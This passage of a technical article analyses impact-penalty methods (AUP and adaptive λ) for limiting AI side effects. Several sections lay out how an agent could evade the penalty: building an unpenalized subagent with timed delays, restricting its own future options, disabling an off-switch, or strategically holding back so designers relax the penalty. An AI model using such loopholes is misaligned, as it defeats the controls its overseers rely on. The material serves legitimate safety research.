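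A part that doubled the earnings would have one sixth of the penalty, even though it would increase the robot's earning power more. Attainable R would be 20 after installing it and 18 before, waiting would lose 0.8, and the penalty would be 2λ/0.8 = 2.5λ. The formula gives the largest penalties to investments that are barely worthwhile, which are not the ones Turner wanted to prevent.

### The off-switch check

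Turner tested the new formula on Correction, the gridworld level with the off-switch. With the 2019 formula and a one-step comparison, the agent disables the switch whenever λ is at most 1, but with the new formula it does so only when λ is at most 0.125.

Turner explains that the agent incurs no penalty for completing the level, only for following the best plan for R on the way there. The last step has no penalty because it ends the level, which reduces attainable R to zero, and the formula ignores decreases. Every earlier step on the shortest route has a penalty of λ/γ. If the goal is nine steps away, the penalty applies to eight steps, and without discounting the agent's return is 1 − 8λ, which is positive when λ is below 1/8, or 0.125.

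With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, the limit is about 0.122 for eight penalized steps and 0.140 for seven. Eight is the better match, although Turner doesn't give the length of the route or the values of λ tested.

This formula gives the agent no particular reason to leave the off-switch alone. Nine steps from the goal, the agent's optimal value is about 0.968. It loses 0.0039 if waiting merely delays it, and the whole 0.968 if waiting leads to shutdown. In both cases the best action avoids the entire loss, so the penalty is 1.004λ. The formula does what Turner intended, which was to stop the penalty from vanishing when an agent prevents a shutdown planned for five minutes later. But preventing the shutdown gets the same penalty as taking a step across an empty room. At a λ of 0.2, the agent would leave the switch alone, but it would also refuse to walk nine steps to a goal in a level with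 no switch.

A critic of the proposal asked for a test in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do it while taking over the world, or do nothing. The critic feared that changing λ would only switch the agent between taking over the world and doing nothing. Correction can't test for this, because the agent can't reach the goal there without disabling the switch. Turner left open whether the formula leads to mild plans in richer environments, and suggested experiments to find out.

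### Why longer tasks need a smaller λ

If each step toward a goal has a penalty of about λ, the highest useful λ depends on how many steps the task takes. These limits are for a single reward of 1 at γ = 0.996:

| Penalized steps before the goal | Highest λ at which the agent finishes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.247 |
| 8 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 0.008 |

With the total auxiliary value as the denominator, the limit was 1 in every gridworld level with a goal reward of 1, however long the route. If a designer tunes λ on a short task with the new formula, the agent will probably never start a long one. Dividing the same movement into ten smaller steps has a similar effect, because each step still has a penalty of about λ. A robot that makes ten decisions per second would need roughly a tenth of the λ that suits a robot that makes one per second.

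The formula also favors quick rewards over longer projects. A commenter compared an action that earns 1 every time with a sequence of actions that earns more, but only at the end. Suppose the sequence takes five steps and earns 8, while the repeated action earns 5 in the same time. The first four steps of the sequence each have a penalty of about λ, so with γ close to 1 the agent prefers the repeated action when λ is above 0.75. This can happen even if the longer project involves no new resources.

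Another commenter calculated that the best plan for R has an infinite total penalty when rewards depend only on the current state, but did not discount the penalties. With discounting, the total is λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or about 251λ at γ = 0.996. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no plan can earn more than 250, so when λ = 1 the agent does better by standing still forever than by following the best plan for R. The commenter's conclusion that the formula discourages good performance, whether or not it involves gaining power, therefore still holds.

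The same commenter showed that a constant denominator would not help. In a predictable world where waiting changes nothing, the penalties for gains in attainable R add up to a penalty on every state the agent visits, proportional to that state's attainable R. The agent would then avoid states that are good for its task.

Turner had a narrower restriction in mind: a factory manager can tell an employee to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity, and the employee can still plan ahead. The commenter asked in reply whether repairing a broken machine, making people work longer hours, or finding better steel would count as increasing capacity. The formula counts every step that brings reward closer, so it doesn't draw such distinctions. About a year later, Turner agreed that it penalizes the agent for moving toward its objective and gave this as one reason for being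 dissatisfied with it.

### Dividing by almost nothing

The loss from waiting is usually small, since an agent that waits for one step can still do nearly everything it could have done before. For an agent nine steps from a goal worth 1, the loss is 0.0039, while attainable R after waiting is about 0.965. Suppose this agent considers a sidestep that leaves it no better placed than waiting would, but its learned values overestimate the result by 0.01. With attainable R as the denominator, this error would cause a penalty of about 0.01λ. With the loss from waiting as the denominator, it causes a penalty of 0.01/0.0039, or about 2.6λ, which is more than the correct penalty for a step toward the goal.

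An error in the denominator can stop the agent altogether. If the agent overestimates the value of waiting by 0.004, waiting appears to be the best action and the estimated denominator becomes zero.

Turner and colleagues derived an error limit for the 2019 formula. With a λ of 0.1, the numerator and the denominator must each be accurate to within about 0.0002 to keep the adjusted reward accurate to within 0.01. Their convergence proof also requires the denominator to have a positive minimum, but the new denominator is zero wherever waiting is the best action.

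When the denominator is zero, Turner's rule is that the agent does nothing. This is reasonable if the zero is correct, because the agent loses no primary reward by waiting for that step. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, it also loses none by following the rule repeatedly. Without discounting, it could postpone a job forever, because doing the job one step later would always be just as good.

The rule creates a sudden jump. When the denominator is exactly zero, the agent must wait, but when it is one millionth, the agent may take the best action for a penalty of about λ. A learning agent can't reliably distinguish these cases. Setting a fixed minimum for the denominator would stop small errors from causing large penalties, but it would also weaken the penalty for genuine small gains, which the new denominator was meant to preserve.

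### A second agent without a penalty

The most serious objection concerns a subagent, a second agent that the first one builds. Rewards count no matter which agent brings them about, but the penalty applies only to the first agent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong analyzes a robot that can assemble another robot from nearby parts. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach it.

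The first robot programs the second to do nothing for two turns and then follow whatever policy the first robot chooses. During those two turns, the first robot could still go straight to the button, so activating the second robot changes nothing that the penalty measures. Afterward the first robot always waits, so the penalty compares waiting with waiting and is zero whatever the second robot does.

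Using R in place of the auxiliary goal makes the subagent loophole harder to exploit, because each step toward a useful subagent should raise attainable R. A commenter named Ofer first pointed out that the loophole remains, and Armstrong described to Turner how the agent could time the construction. If the subagent is ready on schedule, it holds the first agent back for a turn and then maximizes R. If the first agent pauses once and finishes the subagent a turn late, the subagent maximizes R immediately, so pausing causes no overall delay.

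Neither Armstrong nor Turner gives numbers, but a small example shows how the fraction changes. Suppose γ is 0.9, the subagent needs three more turns of work, and once it is free to act it will collect discounted reward worth 100. The first row below shows Armstrong's schedule before any pause, and the second shows it after one pause.

| Situation | Attainable R after building | Attainable R after waiting | Numerator | Denominator | Penalty for building |
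|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| One turn late | 81 | 72.9 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 1.11λ |
| Adding a delay with each turn of work | 72.9 | 72.9 | 0 | 7.29 | 0 |

In the first row, Turner's rule makes the agent wait. The agent then falls a turn behind, and every remaining turn of work has the usual penalty. So the timing trick fails if building this subagent is the best plan for R. Armstrong's version assumes only that building is close to the best plan. If the agent has a slightly better option that it would lose by waiting, the denominator is above zero. The numerator can still be zero, in which case building has no penalty.

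In the third row, the agent extends the trick so that it always has such an option. With each turn of work, it also adds one turn of delay, which it cannot later remove, to the subagent's program. Its attainable R stays at 72.9 throughout the construction, so the numerator is zero on every turn. The denominator is 7.29 because the agent could have raised attainable R to 81 by working without adding the delay.

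The delays move the subagent's start from three turns away to six. At γ = 0.9, this lowers the plan's value from 72.9 to 53.1. A patient agent with γ = 0.996 gives up very little to escape the penalty. The plan's value falls only from 98.8 to 97.6, and the agent prefers the delayed version to the penalized one when λ is above about 0.4.

Once the subagent is running, it can gather as much power as it likes, and the first agent can wait forever. If the first agent still has something useful to do, the subagent can restrict it so that its attainable R is the same whether it acts or waits. Suppose its attainable R at the next step is 100 either way, and it can earn 1 immediately by pressing a lever. The numerator is 0 and the denominator is 1, so pressing the lever has no penalty. If the first agent can't earn any immediate reward, the denominator is also 0, and under the rule it waits.

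Comparing outcomes several steps ahead is only a partial defense. For the auxiliary version, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a subagent that preserves the first agent's attainable utility while the first agent follows the comparison policy, but is free to act as soon as the first agent does anything else. If the comparison policy is to wait, however, the subagent must keep some restrictions, because the first agent waits both in the comparison and in reality, and the subagent cannot tell the two apart.

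Armstrong makes the more general point that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions, even without a subagent. A robot that disables its ability to turn can walk past a forbidden doorway without becoming more able to enter it. This also makes the problem hard to solve by banning subagents, because designers would have to distinguish a subagent from a boulder that the robot has set rolling.

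### Turner's replies

Turner had already considered a subagent that makes acting and waiting equally good for R. Turner argued that such a subagent would prevent the agent from getting better at its own goal, so the agent would have no reason to build it. This argument holds for a subagent that only restricts the agent, but not for one that also pursues R, because the first agent then no longer needs to be able to pursue R itself.

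Turner accepted that the agent might build a subagent to smooth out small changes in attainable R, and listed the incentive to commit to inaction as early as possible among the main remaining problems. Turner also basically agreed with Armstrong's wider point about self-imposed restrictions and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive.

Turner still expected a solution. Critics had said several times that a flaw doomed AUP, and each time a design change had fixed it. This objection had survived all the revisions, which Turner took as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder to resolve than the others. In a later discussion, Turner thought it somewhat more likely than not that no clean solution exists, but admitted to not having thought hard about one.

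### Which action counts as doing nothing

Both parts of the fraction depend on ∅, which Turner called the only remaining arbitrary choice. Turner thought a randomly selected action would work equally well, and that the choice would cause problems only if the action systematically helped the agent gain attainable R.

An action that harms the agent also causes trouble if it is used as ∅. Suppose attainable R at the next step is 101 after the best action, 100 if the agent stands still and 20 after a random action that breaks its arm. If standing still is ∅, it has no penalty and the best action has a penalty of about λ. If the random action is ∅, standing still has a penalty of about (80/81)λ, or 0.99λ, and the best action still has a penalty of about λ. The penalty for improving the agent's position is then almost the same as the penalty for avoiding a broken arm.

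The choice of ∅ also determines what a very cautious agent does. An agent with a large λ stands still if ∅ is true inaction. If ∅ is a random action, the agent can avoid a penalty only by taking that action or another that leaves it no better placed. Random actions can be dangerous in a factory or a laboratory.

Even true inaction is sometimes a poor comparison. In another 2020 discussion of AUP, Turner acknowledged that driving a car gives strange results, because an agent that does nothing at the wheel will crash. Compared with crashing, ordinary steering looks like a large gain in attainable utility, so the agent incurs a penalty for it at every step. Turner suggested choosing a more suitable inaction policy, such as one that brings the car safely to a stop.

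## Starting with a strict penalty and relaxing it

The denominators described so far are meant to make a given λ equally strict in different environments. Turner also proposed a procedure that doesn't require knowing a good λ in advance. Designers start with a penalty so strict that the agent does nothing, relax it in small steps, and stop as soon as the agent does something useful. If the units make every penalty 100 times too large, the search only needs about seven more halvings of λ.

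In the 2018 version, relaxing the penalty means slowly raising the impact budget N from a small value. Turner's reason for stopping early was that nobody knows which new plans a budget of N + 1 permits until the agent has that budget. The 2019 gridworld sweep suggested that lowering λ could work the same way.

### Which plan comes first

In 2020, Turner worked out when this search reaches a useful plan before a catastrophic one. Every plan has a utility u and a nonnegative impact I, and the agent picks the plan with the highest u − I/R. The designers gradually raise R, which lowers λ because λ = 1/R. For AUP, u is a plan's total discounted primary reward, and I is its total discounted penalty before multiplication by λ.

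A plan with more utility and more impact overtakes another plan when

λ < (difference in utility) / (difference in impact)

Suppose a useful plan has a utility of 0.5 and an impact of 1, while a catastrophe has a utility of 1. Doing nothing scores 0. The table gives the scores for two versions of the catastrophe.

| λ | Useful plan | Catastrophe with impact 10 | Catastrophe with impact 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
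| 1 | −0.5 | −9 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | −5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −3 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.925 |

The useful plan beats inaction when λ is below 0.5. A catastrophe with an impact of 10 beats the useful plan only when λ is below 0.5/9, or about 0.056, so the designers have a wide range in which to stop lowering λ. If the catastrophe's impact is only 1.5, it beats inaction once λ falls below about 0.67. The agent's first action is then the catastrophe, and no λ makes it choose the useful plan. With these utilities, the search can find the useful plan only if the catastrophe has more than twice the useful plan's impact.

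Turner proved that each plan is best over at most one unbroken range of λ. As λ falls, the agent moves to plans with more utility and more impact and never returns to an earlier one. Each move gains less utility per unit of added impact than the one before. At a high enough λ, the agent picks the plan with the most utility among those with the least impact, and at a low enough λ it maximizes utility.

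### The conditions for a safe gap

Turner's main theorem needs four numbers. With utilities between 0 and 1, the designers choose a range of satisfactory utilities, from l to h. They also need a lower limit C on the impact of catastrophes and an upper limit S on the impact of satisfactory plans. The conditions are:

- No catastrophic plan has an impact below C.
- Every plan with a utility between l and h has an impact of at most S, unless another plan offers more utility for no more impact.
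- At least one plan meets the second condition.

A satisfactory plan should then win by the time λ has fallen to (h − l)/S, while no catastrophe can beat inaction until λ is below 1/C. Turner calls the search α-buffered if the first value is at least 1 + α times the second:

(C/S) · (h − l) ≥ 1 + α

A refined version compares the catastrophe with a satisfactory plan instead of with inaction:

(C/S − 1) · (h − l)/(1 − l) ≥ 1 + α

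If catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of satisfactory plans, and satisfactory utilities range from 0.4 to 0.7, the left-hand sides are 3 and 4.5. Turner calls the second result 4.5-buffering, but by the definition α is 3.5.

The third condition is slightly too weak as Turner words it. Suppose the only plan in the range has a utility of 0.4 and an impact of 1, and a second plan has a utility of 0.39 and an impact of 0.1. As λ decreases, a catastrophe with a utility of 1 and an impact of 10 overtakes the second plan at about 0.062. The satisfactory plan overtakes the second plan only at about 0.011, so it is never chosen. The guarantee holds if some satisfactory plan has a utility of h, which is the condition in Turner's informal version.

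The designers don't have to list every plan or know how bad a catastrophe could get. C/S is a ratio, so they don't need to choose units of impact either. Turner acknowledged that their reasoning about this ratio would still be informal, but thought it would at least be about the right quantity.

### The first setting and the size of the steps

The buffer is relative, so it doesn't determine where R should start. Turner suggests setting R to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. This starting point is safe if every catastrophe has more impact than making a paperclip, because the agent's utility is at most 1.

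However, equal steps in R cause large relative changes in λ at first. Moving from one paperclip to two halves it. If the agent prefers the useful plan once R reaches 1.1 and the catastrophe once R reaches 1.65, it does nothing at R = 1 and causes the catastrophe at R = 2. To be sure of trying a λ that produces the useful plan before the catastrophe, the designers must divide λ by less than 1 + α at each step. At a budget of 1,000 paperclips, adding one more changes λ by only 0.1%, so the problem affects tasks that need very little impact.

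In the main example, designers who start at λ = 100 and keep halving it reach 0.39 after eight steps, and the agent carries out the useful plan. Three more halvings would lower λ to 0.049 and lead to the catastrophe.

### How a denominator changes the gap

Dividing the penalty by a constant or changing the units of the primary reward multiplies both limits on λ by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. Neither change matters much to designers who search for λ by repeated halving.

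A state-dependent denominator can narrow or widen the gap. Suppose the catastrophe has a raw penalty of 10, but the agent can first move, at a penalty of 0.25, to a state where the denominator is 8 instead of 1. The catastrophe's total impact is then 0.25 + 10/8 = 1.5, and the search fails as in the last column of the table. In the earlier crate example, dividing by the auxiliary total widened the useful range from a factor of 1.25 to about 14.

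That denominator also limits how large C can be, because it caps the scaled penalty for a single destructive action at 1. The gap can still be wide if the useful plan has an impact of 0.05. But if finishing the task ends the episode, finishing alone has a penalty of about 1, and destroying nearly everything on the way adds at most another 1. If the destruction raises the utility from 0.5 to 1, both plans start to score higher than inaction at λ = 0.5, and the catastrophic plan scores highest at every lower value.

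### A penalty or a hard cap

The designers could instead forbid every plan whose impact exceeds a limit and let the agent pick the best of the rest. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the standard framework for this, the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximizes one expected quantity subject to limits on others. The paper develops a stricter alternative, a lexicographic objective, in which even the smallest gain in safety takes priority over any gain in reward. With the AUP penalty as the safety measure, such an agent would choose only among the plans with the least impact, as it would with a very large λ.

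A commenter on Turner's theorems preferred a cap on impact to a penalty. The commenter would not want an agent to carry out a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, since it would probably involve taking over the universe. A penalty would rule this plan out only if λ were above 10⁹⁵⁰. Turner replied that utility is bounded between 0 and 1, so any λ above 10⁻⁵⁰ would rule the plan out. Turner also said there were good theoretical reasons against caps, without giving them, but agreed that the condition for a safe gap is simpler with a cap.

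The bound resolves the problem in the example, but it doesn't ensure that the agent is useful. If a reward function has one extremely large entry and designers rescale it so that its maximum is 1, the rewards for all ordinary tasks shrink to almost nothing. The difference h − l is then tiny, and the theorem no longer guarantees a gap.

With a cap, the gap is the ratio of the two impacts. The comparison below uses a useful plan with an impact of 1 and a catastrophe with a utility of 1.

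| Utility of useful plan | Impact of catastrophe | Gap with a cap | Gap with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 times | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 times | None |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 times | 18 times |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 times | 4.5 times |

If the catastrophe has k times the useful plan's impact, the penalty gives a wider gap than the cap when the useful plan's utility is above k/(2k − 1), which is 0.53 for k = 10. So a penalty suits tasks that the agent can do almost perfectly without much impact, because the catastrophe then adds little utility. A cap is better when the useful plan's utility is mediocre.

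*Low impact agency* (2023) suggests borrowing from economics and allowing only actions on the efficient frontier, where no alternative offers more value for the same impact. Gradually raising a cap on impact selects every plan on that frontier in turn, but relaxing a penalty skips some of them, including the useful plan in the second row.

A cap also doesn't have to be adjusted to the scale of the utilities, as λ does, because multiplying every utility by 10 doesn't change which plan is best within the limit. But the limit is still in units of impact, so a cap needs a sensible denominator as much as a penalty does.

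### Combining the objectives nonlinearly

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested how these methods respond to a change of units, using a different penalty. Their agents had a primary objective and an alignment objective, which was a handwritten penalty for a known side effect. The agents learned separate Q-values for each objective and combined them in one of several ways. To change the units, the researchers multiplied one objective at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100.

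One agent added the two values, as a weighted penalty does. Another used a threshold, much like a cap. A third, called SFELLA, transformed each value x before adding, using ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − e⁻ˣ for losses, so each further unit of gain adds less and each further unit of loss subtracts more. The table gives average scores over 5,000 episodes of learning (higher is better). In the first level, dropped bottles break permanently, and in Sokoban the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner.

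| Level and change | Sum | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles, unchanged | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| Bottles, primary × 100 | 1.35 | 6.40 | 1.81 |
| Bottles, alignment × 100 | 6.05 | −3.49 | −0.48 |
| Sokoban, unchanged | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 |
| Sokoban, primary × 100 | −14.97 | −10.97 | 10.82 |
| Sokoban, alignment × 0.01 | −14.98 | −14.97 | −14.97 |

The threshold agent's scores barely changed when the primary objective grew, as the theory of caps predicts. In Sokoban, the agent failed once the alignment penalty was a hundredth of its original size, probably because the damage no longer crossed the threshold.

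SFELLA also performed well with a larger primary objective. Multiplying a large gain by 100 adds only about 4.6 to its logarithm, and the commenter's utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would shrink to about 2,300. The exponential magnifies losses, so a loss of 3 becomes about −19 and a loss of 300 becomes a number with 131 digits. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a workshop paper on the same method, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas explain that they designed the functions for values mostly between −3 and 3. The nonlinear method therefore needs a scale term too, and they suggest first dividing each objective by its average distance from zero, citing AUP's denominators as earlier examples of such scaling.

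The evidence for SFELLA is mixed. In the unchanged Sokoban level, it scored 11.06 in the workshop paper but −10.29 in the other paper, which averaged 100 runs. After training, the best of the new methods performed about as well as the threshold agent, so the advantage concerns mistakes made while learning. When the researchers transformed the rewards instead of the Q-values, which is closer to AUP, SFELLA lost its advantage in the bottles level.

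### How relaxing the penalty can fail

Turner agreed with an early critic that the procedure invites abuse by greedy designers. Diminishing returns make this worse. If the main example had a third plan with a utility of 0.7 and an impact of 3, designers would have to lower λ below 0.1 to get it, and the agent would choose the catastrophe below about 0.043. Their λ would then be at most 2.3 times the dangerous value, whereas designers who settle for the first useful plan can stop at nine times the dangerous value in the original example.

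Designers could avoid some of this pressure by exempting the effect they want. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) argues that designers often understand the intended effect much better than the possible disasters, and can build specific loopholes for it. Suppose an exemption cuts the useful plan's impact from 1 to 0.2 and leaves the catastrophe's at 1.5. The agent then chooses the useful plan as λ falls from 2.5 to about 0.38, whereas without the exemption it would not choose that plan at any λ.

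An agent might also hold back at a strict setting so that its designers relax the penalty. Turner expected the agent to do its best within its small impact budget, because it would have no reason to cooperate with a later version with a larger one. His reasoning holds if the agent judges its future by its present λ. At λ = 0.4, the useful plan is worth 0.1 and the catastrophe −3, so the agent gains nothing from a later self that causes the catastrophe. But an agent that expects to be scored by the λ in force at the time could wait without penalty until λ is 0.05 and then score 0.5 by causing the catastrophe.

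Designers may also misread the results of a learning agent. In an early version of the 2019 experiments, an agent with N = 90 stopped a person from eating sushi. Turner attributed this to the learning process, because planning agents with the same budget and the same learned auxiliary values behaved well. Bad behavior at one step therefore doesn't prove that the budget is too large. A better planner might also behave differently with a budget that seemed safe for the learning agent.

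Turner defended the 2018 procedure partly because it let designers learn from experience. In the 2022 thesis, however, Turner writes that trial and error cannot deal with extinction risks. The two positions are compatible only if the designers can establish the gap before the first run. The theorem specifies what they must establish, but according to *Low impact agency*, using even a correct impact penalty as a satisfactory constraint is still an open problem.

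The gap also depends on which plans the agent can find, and it can find more as it becomes more able. Suppose designers stop at λ = 0.4 when every catastrophe the agent can find has an impact of at least 10. Later it finds a way to cause one with a measured impact of 1.5. This plan scores 0.4 and the useful plan scores 0.1, so the agent switches to the catastrophe even though λ has not changed. To prevent this, either C must cover plans that the agent has not yet discovered, or the designers must return to a strict penalty and repeat the search whenever the agent's abilities improve.

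## Adjusting λ from observed harm

Relaxing the penalty by hand ends with a fixed λ, which may stop being suitable when the environment or the agent's abilities change. In 2026, Overman and Bayati proposed changing λ continually while the agent works. After every step, the designers measure the harm and apply this rule:

next λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ measures the harm done in that step on a scale from 0 to 1. The target rate α is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and the step size η sets how far λ moves after each observation. The agent becomes more cautious when the loss is above the target and less cautious when it is below.

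Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, also loosens the definition of the penalty. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest value of

U(s,a) − λ · (|q₁(s,a) − q₁(s,∅)| + … + |qₙ(s,a) − qₙ(s,∅)|)

U scores how well an action serves the primary task. The auxiliary scores q₁, …, qₙ can be Q-values, as in AUP, or any other numerical ratings, such as honesty scores from a small language model. The baseline action ∅ can differ from state to state, and the agent chooses it in a tie. The formula has no scale term because the rule adjusts λ anyway.

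The update rule comes from statistics. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) used such a rule to widen or narrow prediction ranges depending on how often they had missed the true value. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, extended it to decisions, such as how far a robot should stay from pedestrians. In their general rule, a larger λ makes the agent bolder, so Overman and Bayati reverse the sign.

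### Five steps by hand

In an invented example, a robot can wait or take a harmful shortcut. The shortcut scores 0.3 more than waiting on the primary task and changes the auxiliary scores by 2 in total, so its net score is 0.3 − 2λ. The shortcut has a loss of 1, and waiting has a loss of 0. The target is 10%, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.

| Step | λ | Net score of shortcut | Action | Loss | Change in λ |
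|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | Shortcut | 1 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.12 | Shortcut | 1 | +0.09 |
| 3 | 0.18 | −0.06 | Wait | 0 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.17 | −0.04 | Wait | 0 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.16 | −0.02 | Wait | 0 | −0.01 |

The robot waits once more at λ = 0.15, because of the tie, and takes the shortcut again at 0.14. From then on it takes the shortcut once every ten steps, which is the target rate. A fixed λ of 0.15 would have prevented the harm altogether, but this rule lowers λ after every harmless step until the harm returns.

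Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, describe the same instability in prediction ranges, where a constant step size keeps the threshold moving even when the data are steady. They prove that a rule must have some instability if it holds the average miss rate very close to the target from both sides. A forecaster with exactly a 10% chance of missing each time would typically miss between 970 and 1,030 times in 10,000. A rule that must hold the total closer to 1,000 has to correct for luck, so it departs from the right range. Steps that shrink over time would let λ settle, but the rule would then respond more slowly to later changes.

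### The guarantee

Adding up all the updates shows how the average loss depends on λ:

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (η · number of steps)

The average can therefore stay above the target only if λ keeps rising. Overman and Bayati assume that there is a threshold λ̄ at or above which the agent always takes the baseline action, and that this action does no harm. Once λ reaches the threshold, the loss is zero and λ falls again, so it can never exceed λ̄ by more than η. If λ starts at λ₀, no higher than λ̄ + η, then after t + 1 steps

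average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

With a threshold of 2, a starting value of 0 and η = 0.1, the excess term is 21/(t + 1). It falls from 0.21 after 100 steps to 0.021 after 1,000, so with a target of 10%, the upper bound on the average loss falls from 31% to 12.1%. The guarantee holds for any sequence of states, including one that an adversary picks.

Overman and Bayati also show that the early excess can occur. Suppose a harmful action is always available, gains 2 over the baseline and changes the auxiliary scores by 1. With the same settings, the agent takes it 23 times in a row before λ passes 2.

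Designers can avoid this by starting with a strict penalty, as they do when searching by hand. With λ₀ at 2.1, the excess term is zero and the average never exceeds the target. The same holds for any higher start, so designers who don't know the threshold can guess high, though the agent will then stay idle for longer. Unlike designers relaxing λ by hand, who stop when the agent does something useful, this rule keeps lowering λ until the agent does harm.

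### When the assumptions fail

A harmless baseline does not always exist, as the earlier example of driving a car shows. If the baseline action causes harm in 20% of steps and the target is 10%, λ rises by 0.01 per step on average once the agent always takes the baseline. It never comes back down, so the agent never resumes its task. Lekeufack and colleagues warn that designers need domain knowledge to establish that a safe decision exists. Their condition is slightly weaker because it allows a fixed number of steps for caution to take effect. For example, a robot may need several steps to change course.

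The threshold also depends on harm changing the auxiliary scores. If a harmful action scores well on the primary task but leaves every auxiliary score unchanged, its penalty is zero at any λ. Each time the agent takes that action, the loss raises λ, which rules out more harmless actions but leaves the harmful one available.

Finally, the designers must observe the losses. Observing them up to D steps late adds only D/(t + 1) to the bound. Random measurement errors largely cancel. Errors with a typical size of 0.1 raise the bound after 1,000 steps by less than 0.01, at 95% confidence. Systematic errors persist, so if the designers notice only half of the harmful steps and the rule holds the observed rate at 10%, the true rate is 20%.

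### The units reappear in η

The rule removes the need to choose λ in advance. If the designers double the number of auxiliary scores, the penalties roughly double and λ settles at about half its previous value. In the paper's code-writing experiment, the actual rates stayed within about two percentage points of their targets as the number of auxiliary scores varied from one to ten.

But η has the same units as λ, and the excess term depends on the ratio λ̄/η, a consequence the paper does not discuss. If the designers divide all auxiliary scores by 100 and leave η at 0.1, the threshold rises from 2 to 200. The excess term becomes 2,001/(t + 1), which is too large to guarantee anything in the first 1,000 steps. In the worst case above, the agent would do harm 2,223 times in a row instead of 23.

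Multiplying the scores by 100 instead lowers the threshold to 0.02. A single harmful step then raises λ by 0.09, well above the threshold, and the agent takes only the baseline action for about nine steps, even if harmless work is available. Multiplying the primary score U by 10 raises the threshold tenfold, so η also needs to be changed in that case.

A scale term could therefore still help with this method by making one value of η suitable for several environments, though it would not be needed to fix the long-run rate.

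### A gridworld with seasons

Overman and Bayati compare their rule with a fixed λ on a 10-by-12 grid inhabited by eight species. The agent scores more the closer it is to a goal cell, and it harms every animal in a cell it enters. A 50-step temperature cycle makes animals plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Each species has one auxiliary goal, whose reward is minus the number of that species' animals in the agent's cell. The baseline is staying put.

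One agent had a fixed λ of 0.2, and the other adjusted λ to bring the share of harmful steps toward a target of 22.5%. Both ran for 70 steps from the same starting conditions in each season.

| Season | λ | Harm | Longest wait (steps) | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | Adjusted | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | Adjusted | 55 | 12 | 36 |

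Adjusting λ reduced harm in summer but nearly tripled it in winter. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm worthwhile because each cell held fewer animals and the agent explored almost twice as many cells. Across both runs, however, the agent that adjusted λ did slightly more harm in total, 116 compared with 107.

This is partly because the loss is 1 if a step harms any animal and 0 otherwise, so harming one animal counts as much as harming ten. When harmful steps become rare in winter, the rule lowers λ until they are about as frequent as the target allows.

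Longer runs give better evidence for the rule. Over five episodes of 1,000 steps, the two agents had almost the same rate of harmful steps, 22.5% with the fixed λ and 22.9% with the adjusted one. The adjusting agent earned more reward, 70 against 62, and its rate of harmful steps varied much less between episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3.

The comparison does not test normalized AUP, because the fixed-λ agent had no scale term. Dividing by the total value of the auxiliary goals would not have worked without changes, since all the auxiliary rewards were zero or negative. Designers could add a constant to make the rewards positive. More animals would then mean a smaller total, and so a stricter penalty in summer even at a fixed λ. It is unknown how much this would help, particularly because Q-values at the experiment's γ of 0.99 can include rewards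 from more than one season.

### Text games

The other test of sequential behavior used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of choose-your-own-adventure games with moral dilemmas. At each step the player has about five options. A language model scored them for the primary task, and a smaller model rated each one for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The larger model also counted ethical violations of 13 kinds. The baseline was the option with the fewest violations. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum, so the baseline had zero loss even when every option involved violations.

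Overman and Bayati ran each setting ten times for 100 steps, with λ starting at 0 and η at 0.1. The table gives the average violation rate and reward in two games.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
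| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Each realized rate was within about three percentage points of its target. In the first game, a 15% target reduced violations by about two fifths without reducing the reward. In the second, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth.

An average loss close to the target is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula for the average loss nearly guarantees it. Over 100 steps with η = 0.1, if λ ends within 0.2 of where it started, the average loss is within two percentage points of the target, whatever the auxiliary scores measure. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) make a similar criticism of prediction ranges in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. A method can achieve the right long-run average while ignoring the data, and a correct average does not guarantee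 that the method is reliable at any particular time.

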